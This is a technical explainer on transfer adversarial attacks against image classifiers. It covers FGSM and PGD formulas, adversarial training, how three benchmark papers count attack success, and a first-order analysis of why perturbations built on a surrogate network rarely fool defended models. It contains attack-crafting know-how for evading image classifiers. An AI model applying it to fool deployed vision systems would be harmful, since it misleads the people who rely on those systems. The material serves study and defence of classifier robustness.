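# Why transferred adversarial examples fail against defended image classifiers, and how attacks are changed to make them work

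## Transfer attacks and defended classifiers: terms and set-up

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. The direct way to make one requires the classifier's own weights, which the attacker uses to work out in which direction to change each pixel. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead makes the image using another classifier, whose weights are available, and then shows it to the target classifier. This works surprisingly often against ordinary classifiers but mostly fails against those with a good defence. In *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), the same attack changed the prediction of a standard ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer network) on about 58% of images, but that of a ResNet-50 defended by adversarial training on fewer than 2%.

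Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, does not eliminate its adversarial examples. An attacker with the defended network's weights can still find them for a large share of images, under the same limit on how far the image may change. This makes it puzzling that adversarial images built on other networks fail against the defended one.

### How transfer came to light, and why it matters

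*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named adversarial examples and reported that they transfer between networks. Networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights misclassified a fair share of the images perturbed to fool the original network. So did networks trained on a separate half of the training data, which showed that the perturbations were not an accident of one training run.

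Secrecy therefore protects a deployed classifier less than it seems to. Keeping the weights private stops an attacker from computing gradients on the model, and limiting or logging queries hampers an attacker who probes it. Neither measure stops someone who develops the attack entirely on a downloaded network and then submits a single finished image. For example, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed an altered photograph of a washing machine that an image-recognition app on a phone misread, although they had built the image without access to the app's model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared the situation to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. They argued that a production system has to validate its inputs rather than trust them.

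### Images, budgets and goals

Here $x$ is an image, written as a list of pixel values, $y$ is its correct label, and $f$ is the classifier, a network with weights $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ grows as the network gives the correct label less probability, and is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to get $x^{adv} = x + \delta$, and succeeds if $f(x^{adv}) \neq y$ and $\delta$ is small.

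"Small" needs a measure, and two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The budget $\epsilon$ is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation, measured in a chosen norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each pixel value can change by up to $\epsilon$, regardless of how much the others change. The $\ell_2$ norm limits all the changes combined, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the rest. The same $\epsilon$ therefore allows very different perturbations under the two norms. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each one changes by 4/255 of the full brightness range, the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ size is 4/255, or about 0.016, and its $\ell_2$ size is about 6.1.

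Most work on transfer uses $\ell_\infty$. Budgets are written as fractions of 255 because computers store images with 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so 4/255 allows a change of up to four levels up or down. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from the observation that a change smaller than one level is lost when the image is stored, and that a classifier should not react to it. Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16 levels or fewer, reasoning that people see such a change as slight noise, if they see it at all. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses 4/255 for ImageNet, the large set of labelled photographs on which most of these experiments run. The benchmark of transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 16/255, so a reported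 success rate means little unless the budget is given with it.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label. This can be fairly easy on ImageNet, whose thousand classes include several breeds of sled dog, because the attack may only need to swap one breed for another. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "airplane" for a photograph of a dog. The "target" in "targeted attack" is this label, not the target model. Targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer because both networks must predict the same wrong label.

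Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round, as a search for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that yields a chosen label. Later work mostly fixes the budget and looks for the most harmful perturbation inside it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

### What the attacker knows

The attacker uses one model, the surrogate, to build an image meant to fool another model, the target. In papers, the surrogate is also called the "source" or "substitute", and the target the "victim".

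In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's architecture, weights and gradients, and so doesn't need a surrogate. In a query attack, the attacker lacks these but can send images to the target and adjust them based on its output, which may be all the class scores or only the top label. In a transfer attack, the attacker has neither the target's internals nor its outputs. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) defines this as a setting where the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates and sends the target no queries while making the image.

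"Black-box attack" covers both of the last two, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a survey by Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), describes black-box attackers only as people who query. Some attacks combine queries and transfer. Biggio and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, were early users of a surrogate classifier, and they advised training it on the target's labels where the attacker could get them. Papernot and colleagues did this when they attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to train each substitute. The final images in such an attack do transfer, but the surrogate has already learned something about its target. A strict transfer attack relies only on what the two models share because they learned the same task.

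In most ImageNet experiments, the surrogate and target were trained on the same photographs with the same thousand labels, which a real attacker could not count on.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer only for images that already fool the surrogate. Untargeted transfer occurs if the target model also misclassifies the image, and targeted transfer occurs if the target model also classifies it as $t$.

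### Building the image

Nearly every attack in this field descends from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one number per pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Training a network instead uses the gradient with respect to the weights. In a transfer attack, $\theta$ is the surrogate's weights, and the formula uses nothing from the target.

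The sign function looks crude, though there is a reason for it. For a small perturbation the loss changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value $i$. Each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ independently of the others, so the sum is largest when every one of them sits at the end of its range on the side that raises the loss. The total rise is then $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. If the gradients have average size $m$ and there are $n$ pixel values, this comes to $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the size of the image while the budget stays put. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as the main explanation of adversarial examples: a great many changes, each too small to matter, all push the same way. (Under an $\ell_2$ budget the best small step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\epsilon$, and a pixel with a weak gradient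 hardly moves.)

The argument assumes that the loss is close to a straight line across the whole budget. For a deep network it often isn't, and one large step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\big)\Big\}$$

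The step size is $\alpha$, and clipping moves any pixel value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside the valid range from 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues used 20 steps of one level each for a budget of 16. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses ten steps of 1.6 levels for the same budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, repeats the same update from a random starting point within the budget:

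$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\big)\Big)$$

The random offset $u$ satisfies $\|u\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, and $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ projects the result onto the nearest permitted image. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, that projection is clipping, so PGD differs from I-FGSM only in its random start. Papers use the two names loosely; Awad and colleagues, for example, describe a PGD that starts at the clean image. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes $t$ more probable.

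This example applies the PGD update formula once to three pixel values, with a budget of 4 levels and a step of 2 levels. A random start has already shifted the values by +3, +1 and −1. The gradients are invented.

| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 123 | +0.020 | 125 | 124 |
| 253 | 254 | +0.0003 | 256 | 255 |
| 37 | 36 | −0.9 | 34 | 34 |

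The value that began at 120 cannot go above 124, so its step is cut in half. The one that began at 253 has a limit of 257, but no pixel value can exceed 255. The last one moves down because its gradient is negative, and 34 is above its lower limit of 33. Its gradient is 3,000 times as large as the one in the row above, but both values took a step of the same size because the sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel. Plain FGSM, starting from the original values with the same signs, would have reached 124, 255 and 33 in one step.

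### Adversarial training and the other defences

A standard model learns weights that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training asks for weights that make the loss small on the worst image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner maximisation is the white-box attack from before: hold the weights fixed and look for the perturbation that hurts this network most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the perturbed images. In practice the two alternate. For each small batch of images the training program runs a few PGD steps against the current weights, computes how the loss on the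 resulting images depends on the weights, and adjusts the weights to lower it. It then throws those images away, since the network has changed and the next attack has to start afresh. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch. Each step takes another pass forward and back through the network, so training costs roughly eight times as much as usual.

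Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on freshly generated FGSM images, mixed in equal parts with clean ones. But a network trained on a one-step attack like FGSM can learn to resist that attack's narrow range of images and remain vulnerable to an iterated attack, which is why PGD, an iterated attack, replaced FGSM in training.

In principle, if the objective's inner maximum is low enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on that image, including one from a transfer attack. But PGD finds a high point of the loss and cannot certify that it is the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and got similar final losses, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. A larger limitation is that training never drives the worst-case loss to zero across all images, and white-box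 attackers exploit the images where it stays high.

Ensemble adversarial training (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) adds adversarial images built on other networks to the training data, which directly prepares the model for transfer attacks. Input preprocessing alters the image before classification, for instance by compressing or resizing it, to try to disrupt the perturbation. Purification uses a separate network trained to remove perturbations. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. "Defended model" can mean a model that uses any of these defences. Of the five defences in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one is an adversarially trained network, one is randomised smoothing, and three clean the image before classifying it.

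## How much transfer a defence removes, and how success is counted

Published success rates for the same transfer attack against an adversarially trained network vary widely. For DI (diverse inputs), which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient step, Djilani and colleagues measured 2.2%, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, measured 22.9%, and Wang and colleagues measured 41.4%. They attacked different networks under different budgets, so some variation is expected. But much of it probably comes from whether the score includes images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

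### Three evaluations

All three groups attacked ImageNet classifiers and built most of their results on one standard surrogate.

| | Djilani and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 from ImageNet's validation set, the same ones RobustBench uses | 5,000 from the validation set, all of which four standard networks classify correctly | 1,000 from a set compatible with ImageNet |
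| Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | 4/255, with repeats at 8/255 and 16/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | 10, with repeats at 20 and 50 | 10 or 50 | 10 untargeted, 300 targeted |
| Main surrogate | WideResNet-50-2 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Undefended targets | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception-v3, one vision transformer | VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3, four vision transformers |
| Adversarially trained targets | Nine models from RobustBench | Two trained under $\ell_\infty$, one under $\ell_2$ | One |
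| A success is | a changed label | a wrong label | a wrong label |

Djilani and colleagues chose the small budget deliberately. They objected that earlier work had tested attacks with large budgets on small, undefended networks, so they took their protocol and defended targets from RobustBench. Four of their attacks query the target and are relevant here only for comparison.

Zhao and colleagues were more concerned with unfair comparisons between attacks. Averaging the gradient over several altered copies of an image helps almost any attack that alters its inputs, and some papers had compared a new attack using many copies with an old one using a single copy. Zhao and colleagues gave similar attacks the same settings. They ran most iterative attacks for 50 steps but stopped those built on momentum after ten, because those can transfer worse when they run for longer. Wang and colleagues covered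 the most attacks, more than a hundred, but used the fewest images, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in their tables is one image.

### Wrong labels and changed labels

The last row of the table matters most. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues count every attacked image that the target labels wrongly. Over $n$ images the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big]$$

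where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Djilani and colleagues define success as a change of label, and compare the target's answer on the attacked image with its own answer on the clean one:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

For a target that makes no mistakes on clean images, $f(x_i) = y_i$ throughout and the two scores agree. For any other target they come apart. Let $e$ be the clean error, the share of unattacked images that the target already gets wrong. Under attack, a share $a$ of all images goes from right to wrong, a share $b$ goes from wrong to right, and a share $c$ moves from one wrong label to another. Then

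$$S = e + a - b \qquad\qquad C = a + b + c$$

An attack that does nothing at all has $a = b = c = 0$. Its $C$ is zero, but its $S$ is $e$.

The remedy is to subtract. The net effect is

$$S - e = a - b$$

and the share of the target's correct predictions that the attack overturned is $a/(1-e)$. A paper that reports only $S$ and $e$ does not reveal $a$ by itself. But $a$ equals the net effect plus $b$, and $b$ cannot be negative, so

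$$\frac{a}{1-e} \;\ge\; \frac{S-e}{1-e}$$

with equality if the attack accidentally corrects none of the target's mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues report clean accuracies in their main table, so clean error can be subtracted from their success rates. Their first adversarially trained network classifies 77.8% of the clean images correctly, so $e$ is 22.2%. Plain PGD, run on the standard ResNet-50, scores 22.1% against it. The clean images would have scored higher by about five images in 5,000. DI scores 22.9%, a net effect of 0.7 points, so it overturned at least $0.7/77.8$, or 0.9%, of the correct predictions. The same DI images score 99.0% against the undefended DenseNet-121, and none of that is clean error because DenseNet-121 was one of the four networks used to select the images.

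Here is the same calculation for five of their targets. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the last column is the lower bound from the inequality above.

| Target | Clean error | PGD score | PGD net effect | DI score | DI net effect | Correct predictions DI overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, undefended | 0.0 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Vision transformer, undefended | 5.3 | 21.2 | 15.9 | 36.9 | 31.6 | 33.4 |
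| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 22.2 | 22.1 | −0.1 | 22.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus layers that denoise features | 18.6 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 23.0 | 61.2 | 38.2 | 62.3 | 39.3 | 51.0 |

PGD's raw score is slightly higher against the $\ell_\infty$ adversarially trained network (22.1%) than against the undefended vision transformer (21.2%). After the subtraction, its score is 15.9 points against the transformer and zero against the defended network. Nearly all the attacks that Zhao and colleagues ran do similarly poorly against the defended network, with 23 of the 24 scoring between 21.7% and 26.0% before the subtraction. The other attack, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, scores 62.0%.

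The $\ell_2$ row shows that adversarial training does not guarantee much by itself. That network trained on perturbations with an $\ell_2$ size of at most 3. A perturbation that moves every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 16/255 has an $\ell_2$ size of about 24, eight times as large. The choice of attack hardly matters on this network, where PGD and DI are one point apart, compared with 19 points on DenseNet-121. This suggests that the network fails under any heavy disturbance, more than that adversarial directions carry over from the surrogate. Random noise of the same size would test this, but the table has no row for it.

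In one column, Zhao and colleagues switch to counting changed labels, because Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, has its own set of labels and its answers can't be checked against ImageNet's. For each attack, they compared the service's top label for 100 images before and after the attack. PGD changed the label for 55% of the images. They rightly warn against comparing that figure with the others.

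The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives no clean error for its adversarially trained network, so clean error cannot be subtracted from the attack scores. The network is a 2020 model trained with a fast, low-compute version of adversarial training. I-FGSM, which has the lowest average score of their gradient-based attacks, scores 39.7% on it, compared with 36.5% on the undefended VGG-16 and less on the other undefended targets. Most of the 39.7% may well be clean error, so the higher score does not show that adversarial training made the network easier to fool.

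Differences between attacks' scores on the same target are still usable, because the clean error is the same for every attack and cancels. Across the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, scores run from 36.5% to 95.3% on VGG-16, a spread of 59 points, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% on the adversarially trained network, a spread of 10 points. Improvements that raise the score a lot on VGG-16 therefore raise it far less on the adversarially trained network.

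Counting changed labels has a weakness too. If a network misclassifies an image with low confidence, a small perturbation may switch it to a different wrong label, and $C$ counts the switch as a success. This inflates the score most for inaccurate networks, because they misclassify more images. At small budgets the effect can't be large, because few labels change in total.

### The drop at 4/255

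Djilani and colleagues ran transfer attacks at 4/255 from the same surrogate against a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The attacks changed the standard model's label on 44% to 90% of images, and the adversarially trained model's label on 1.6% to 2.9%. For each attack, adversarial training removed roughly 94% to 97% of the transfer. These figures exclude one attack that adds the same fixed perturbation to every image.

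Those figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables sometimes disagree. The largest disagreement on the defended network is for LGV, an attack that collects many versions of the surrogate during extra training and uses them all. Its figure is 1.33% in two tables and 2.92% in three others, but the conclusion is the same with either. Results were similar with a deeper standard surrogate, WideResNet-101-2. LGV changed the label on 87.4% of images for the standard ResNet-50 and on 2.2% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

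The defended network still has many adversarial examples at this budget. AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench runs with full access to the model, succeeds on 43.8% of images against the same adversarially trained ResNet-50. RobustBench reports 35.0% accuracy for that network under AutoAttack. The two figures don't add up to 100% because images the network misclassifies without any attack lower its accuracy but are left out of the success rate. Even Square, which uses only the target's confidence scores and no gradients, succeeds on 16%.

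Transfer rates are lower still against the strongest networks in the study, which are large Swin transformers and ConvNeXt convolutional networks adversarially trained with extensive pre-training and data augmentation. Every transfer attack changed these networks' labels on only 0.2% to 1.1% of images. MI-FGSM, which is I-FGSM with momentum, changed the largest Swin model's labels on 0.56% of images, or 28 out of 5,000.

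### Larger budgets and more steps

A budget of 4/255 is a demanding test, and many of the attacks were designed for 16/255. Djilani and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at larger budgets. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of changed labels at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, in that order. The table also includes TI, an attack that blurs the gradient before each step.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
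|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8 / 77.3 / 88.8 | 1.7 / 3.6 / 11.2 | 0.6 / 1.3 / 3.4 |
| DI | 71.3 / 87.1 / 94.6 | 2.2 / 4.4 / 13.1 | 0.9 / 1.8 / 4.5 |
| TI | 43.6 / 66.4 / 83.5 | 2.8 / 5.6 / 18.0 | 1.1 / 2.4 / 6.8 |
| LGV | 90.1 / 98.1 / 99.7 | 2.9 / 5.6 / 15.5 | 1.0 / 1.9 / 4.8 |

Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 multiplies the success rates on the defended ResNet-50 by five or more. The rates are still far below those on the standard network, but the defence now removes about 79% to 88% of the transfer, down from 94% or more. Swin-L is more robust, and at 16/255 it changes its label about a third as often as the defended ResNet-50.

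It is doubtful how much of the increase comes from the transfer of perturbations tailored to each image. The attack left out above, which applies one fixed perturbation to every image, provides a baseline. On the standard ResNet-50 at 4/255 it changes 8.9% of labels, compared with 57.8% for MI-FGSM, so tailoring the perturbation to the image makes a large difference. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 16/255 it changes 9.7%, compared with 11.2% for MI-FGSM, so a perturbation that ignores the image achieves most of the same effect. Some of those changed labels presumably also went from one wrong answer to another, and such changes matter more once the totals reach 10% or 15%.

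This may help explain why Zhao and colleagues found a net effect of about zero for PGD at the same budget of 16/255. Their measure lets accidental corrections cancel against new mistakes, and it ignores hops. Their images are also easier than average, because four standard networks had to classify each one correctly, and a network's prediction is less likely to change on an easy image. The defended network is also different, as it was trained against perturbations of 8/255 built with 30 PGD steps. The published numbers don't show how much each of these contributes.

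Running an attack for more steps helps little against defended networks. With a step size of two levels, ten steps can move a pixel value by at most 20 levels, barely more than a budget of 16, so an attack might do badly at 16/255 just because it stops too early. Djilani and colleagues checked this with 20 and 50 steps. Going from ten steps to 50 improved the attacks against the standard ResNet-50, where MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 88.8% to 93.8%. On the defended ResNet-50, MI-FGSM rose from 11.2% to 13.3% and TI from 18.0% to 20.3%. On Swin-L, the strongest defended network, MI-FGSM rose only from 3.4% to 3.6%, and Admix, which blends a little of other images into the input, fell from 5.1% to 4.4%.

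### Transfer and white-box robustness

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a white-box test. Djilani and colleagues conclude that the ranking broadly holds for transfer attacks too. AutoAttack succeeds on 43% to 51% of images against their three adversarially trained ResNets, and on 26% to 28% against the four Swin and ConvNeXt models. MI-FGSM, a transfer attack, at 4/255 succeeds on 1.3% to 1.7% of images against the ResNets and on 0.4% to 0.6% against the Swin and ConvNeXt models.

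Within each group, the relation does not hold. The ResNet-18 is the weakest defended network under AutoAttack, yet MI-FGSM, DI, TI and LGV do worse against it than against the ResNet-50. Among the larger models, AutoAttack succeeds 27.1% of the time against the base Swin and 26.0% against a Swin more than twice its size, but the transfer rates are no lower against the larger one.

Architecture could also explain the difference between the groups. The surrogate was a WideResNet, which is more similar to the ResNets than to the Swin transformers, and transfer falls as architectures become less similar, even between undefended models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM images built on a ResNet-50 have a success rate of 57.9% on an undefended VGG-16 and 28.1% on an undefended Swin. Architecture could therefore account for a good part of the drop of about two thirds between the defended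 ResNets and the defended Swin and ConvNeXt models. Including an undefended Swin among the targets in RobustBlack would have helped to separate the effect of architecture from that of the defences.

One model clearly departs from the white-box ranking. It blends the outputs of a robust network and a standard one, and AutoAttack succeeds against it on only 25.5% of images, the lowest rate of the nine defended models. But MI-FGSM at 4/255 changes its label on 2.0% of images, the highest rate of the nine. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard network is responsible, because it resembles the surrogates used to build transfer attacks. That is plausible, although they did not test it by separating the two networks. The blend does better at 16/255, where MI-FGSM succeeds on 6.2% of images, compared with 10% to 12% for the defended ResNets and 3.4% for Swin-L. The white-box ranking is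 therefore a reasonable first guide, but a poor one for defences that include an undefended network.

### Targeted attacks

Of the three groups, only Wang and colleagues report how often targeted attacks succeed against an adversarially trained network. Clean error barely affects targeted results, because a network that mislabels a clean image will rarely output the one label the attacker picked out of 999. An attack that leaves images unchanged should therefore score about 0.1% or less, even against a very inaccurate network. So the targeted results are the benchmark's clearest evidence about adversarial training, even though the network's clean error is missing.

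Targeted attacks almost never transfer to the adversarially trained network, where 24 of 25 results are at or below 0.3%. Many of these attacks work well on other networks. L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations as it runs, produces the chosen label on 88.6% of images for MobileNet-v2 and 80.5% for VGG-16, but only 0.2% for the defended network. As an untargeted attack, L2T scores 48.6% on the defended network, so a raw untargeted score can be a poor measure of the attacker's control over the label.

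The remaining result, 45.2%, is for OPS, an attack that combines image transformations with random perturbations. It is strangely high, because OPS reaches its chosen label on only 19.7% of images for VGG-16 and 13.0% for an undefended vision transformer. If the figures are right, adversarial training doubles or triples the attack's success. OPS also scores between 36% and 70% on the four other defences, including 36.3% on randomised smoothing, where no other targeted attack exceeds 0.4%.

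One possible explanation is that the defence columns for OPS count any wrong label as a success, not just the chosen one. All five OPS scores in those columns are higher than those of plain untargeted I-FGSM on the same defences, as they would be if the total included mistakes on clean images. The paper's success formula doesn't settle the question. It mentions only wrong labels, but it clearly can't describe the other targeted rows, many of which are 0.0 on a network that makes mistakes far more often than that. The effect could also be real, since OPS is the strongest of the input-transformation attacks in the untargeted tables. Wang and colleagues do not comment on the number. Without an explanation or a repeat of the experiment, it is weak evidence that any targeted attack built on a standard surrogate succeeds against adversarial training.

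## Why a borrowed perturbation barely raises a robust model's loss

An attacker without access to the target picks a perturbation that raises the surrogate's loss, but it may not raise the target's. The size of any rise depends mostly on how steeply the target's loss changes around the image and how closely the directions that increase the two models' losses align. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula that multiplies these two quantities. Adversarial training lowers both, so a moderate fall in each produces a large drop in transfer.

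### The first-order formula

Write $L$ for the target's loss and $\hat L$ for the surrogate's, and let $g$ and $\hat g$ be their gradients at the clean image. For a small perturbation the target's loss changes by roughly

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\approx\; \delta \cdot g \;=\; \sum_i \delta_i g_i$$

The attacker cannot compute $g$, so $\delta$ has to come from $\hat g$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget the best small step on the surrogate has length $\epsilon$ and follows the surrogate's gradient, which makes $\delta = \epsilon\, \hat g / \|\hat g\|_2$. Substituting this into the line above gives

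$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\approx\; \epsilon\, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} \;=\; \epsilon \, \|g\|_2 \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the surrogate's gradient has cancelled, so a surrogate with a steep loss has no advantage over one with a shallow loss. Only its direction counts. An attacker with the target's own weights has $\varphi = 0$ and gets a rise of $\epsilon \|g\|_2$, the most that any perturbation of that length can achieve while the loss stays close to a straight line. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the change of network.

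Most transfer attacks work under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, where the best small step is $\delta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$. The same substitution gives

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\approx\; \epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\, g_i \;=\; \epsilon \, \|g\|_1 \, A, \qquad A = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\, g_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

Here $\|g\|_1 = \sum_i |g_i|$, and $A$ takes the place of the cosine. It is 1 if the surrogate has the right sign at every pixel value and averages 0 if the surrogate's signs are random. Suppose the target's gradient at three pixel values is +0.5, −0.3 and +0.2, and the surrogate's is positive at all three. The surrogate has the wrong sign at the second value, but the sum is still 0.4 out of a possible 1.0, so $A$ is 40%. If the surrogate's signs are right for a share $q$ of $\|g\|_1$, then $A = 2q - 1$, so they need to be right for only 60% of $\|g\|_1$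 to reach 20% of the maximal effect.

This is why transfer can work between networks whose gradients look nearly unrelated. In the 150,528 dimensions of a standard ImageNet input, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, but it is nearly forty times larger than that.

### Measurements on small classifiers

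Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers far smaller than an ImageNet network. The main task was to tell eights from nines in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each of six kinds of classifier, from linear ones to neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. For most kinds, the simpler version had stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned function simple. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits.

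As the formula predicts, within every kind of classifier that has usable gradients, the more complex version had larger input gradients and made more mistakes under a white-box attack. But gradient norm alone is a poor way to compare networks of different design, because the more complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients and was still not the most vulnerable.

To measure alignment, they computed the cosine for each pair of surrogate and target. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to have more similar perturbations and a higher ratio of the target's error rate under the transfer attack to its error rate under the white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. The main findings held up in a second task, detecting malicious Android apps, where the attacker could only add features to an app.

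They also found that transfer depends on something the formula leaves out, which is how much the surrogate's loss changes when it is trained on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. If the loss changes a lot, its high points are partly accidents of the sample, and the target's loss is unlikely to be high at the same points. The loss of complex surrogates varied more, and attacks made on them transferred worse.

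None of these classifiers was adversarially trained. The experiments support the formula well, but applying it to defended ImageNet networks is an extrapolation that needs its own evidence.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two factors combine. The budget is 4/255, or 0.0157. Both targets initially assign the correct label a probability of 70%.

| | Standard target | Robust target |
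|---|---|---|
| Gradient $\ell_1$ norm, $\|g\|_1$ | 400 | 40 |
| Share of the maximal effect, $A$ | 20% | 5% |
| Rise in loss | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the correct label afterwards | 20% | 68% |

Since the loss is $-\log p$, a rise of $r$ multiplies the probability by $e^{-r}$, which gives the last row.

The predicted label can't change while the correct label has more than half the probability, so for an image that starts at 70%, the loss must rise by at least $\log(0.70/0.50)$, or 0.34. The standard target's loss rises by nearly four times that much, but the robust target's rises by less than a tenth of it. Even if the robust target started at 55%, the attack would lower the probability only to 53%. The images at risk are those where the correct label barely leads, which would fit the one to three percent of labels that transfer attacks change on the defended ResNets at this budget.

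Neither factor alone would have protected this image by a wide margin. With the smaller gradient and the old alignment, the loss would rise by 0.13 and the probability of the correct class would fall to 62%. With the old gradient and the poorer alignment, the loss would rise by 0.31 and the probability would fall to 51%, barely enough to keep the classification correct.

The example also explains why transfer attacks fail to find the many adversarial examples that defended networks have. An attacker with the robust target's weights has $A = 1$ and raises the target's loss by 0.63, twenty times as much as the transfer attack does. The correct label's probability drops to 37%, low enough for another label to have a higher probability.

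### How adversarial training lowers both factors

The reason gradients should shrink is visible in the training objective. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image within the budget, and for a small budget that loss is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon\, \|g\|_1$$

This is the $\ell_\infty$ formula with the network as its own surrogate, so $A = 1$. To a first approximation, then, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the same norm that multiplies the effect of a transferred perturbation.

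Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, start from the same objective and arrive at a penalty on curvature instead. They assume that each training image sits at a local minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero and the first remaining term is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \kappa\, \epsilon^2$$

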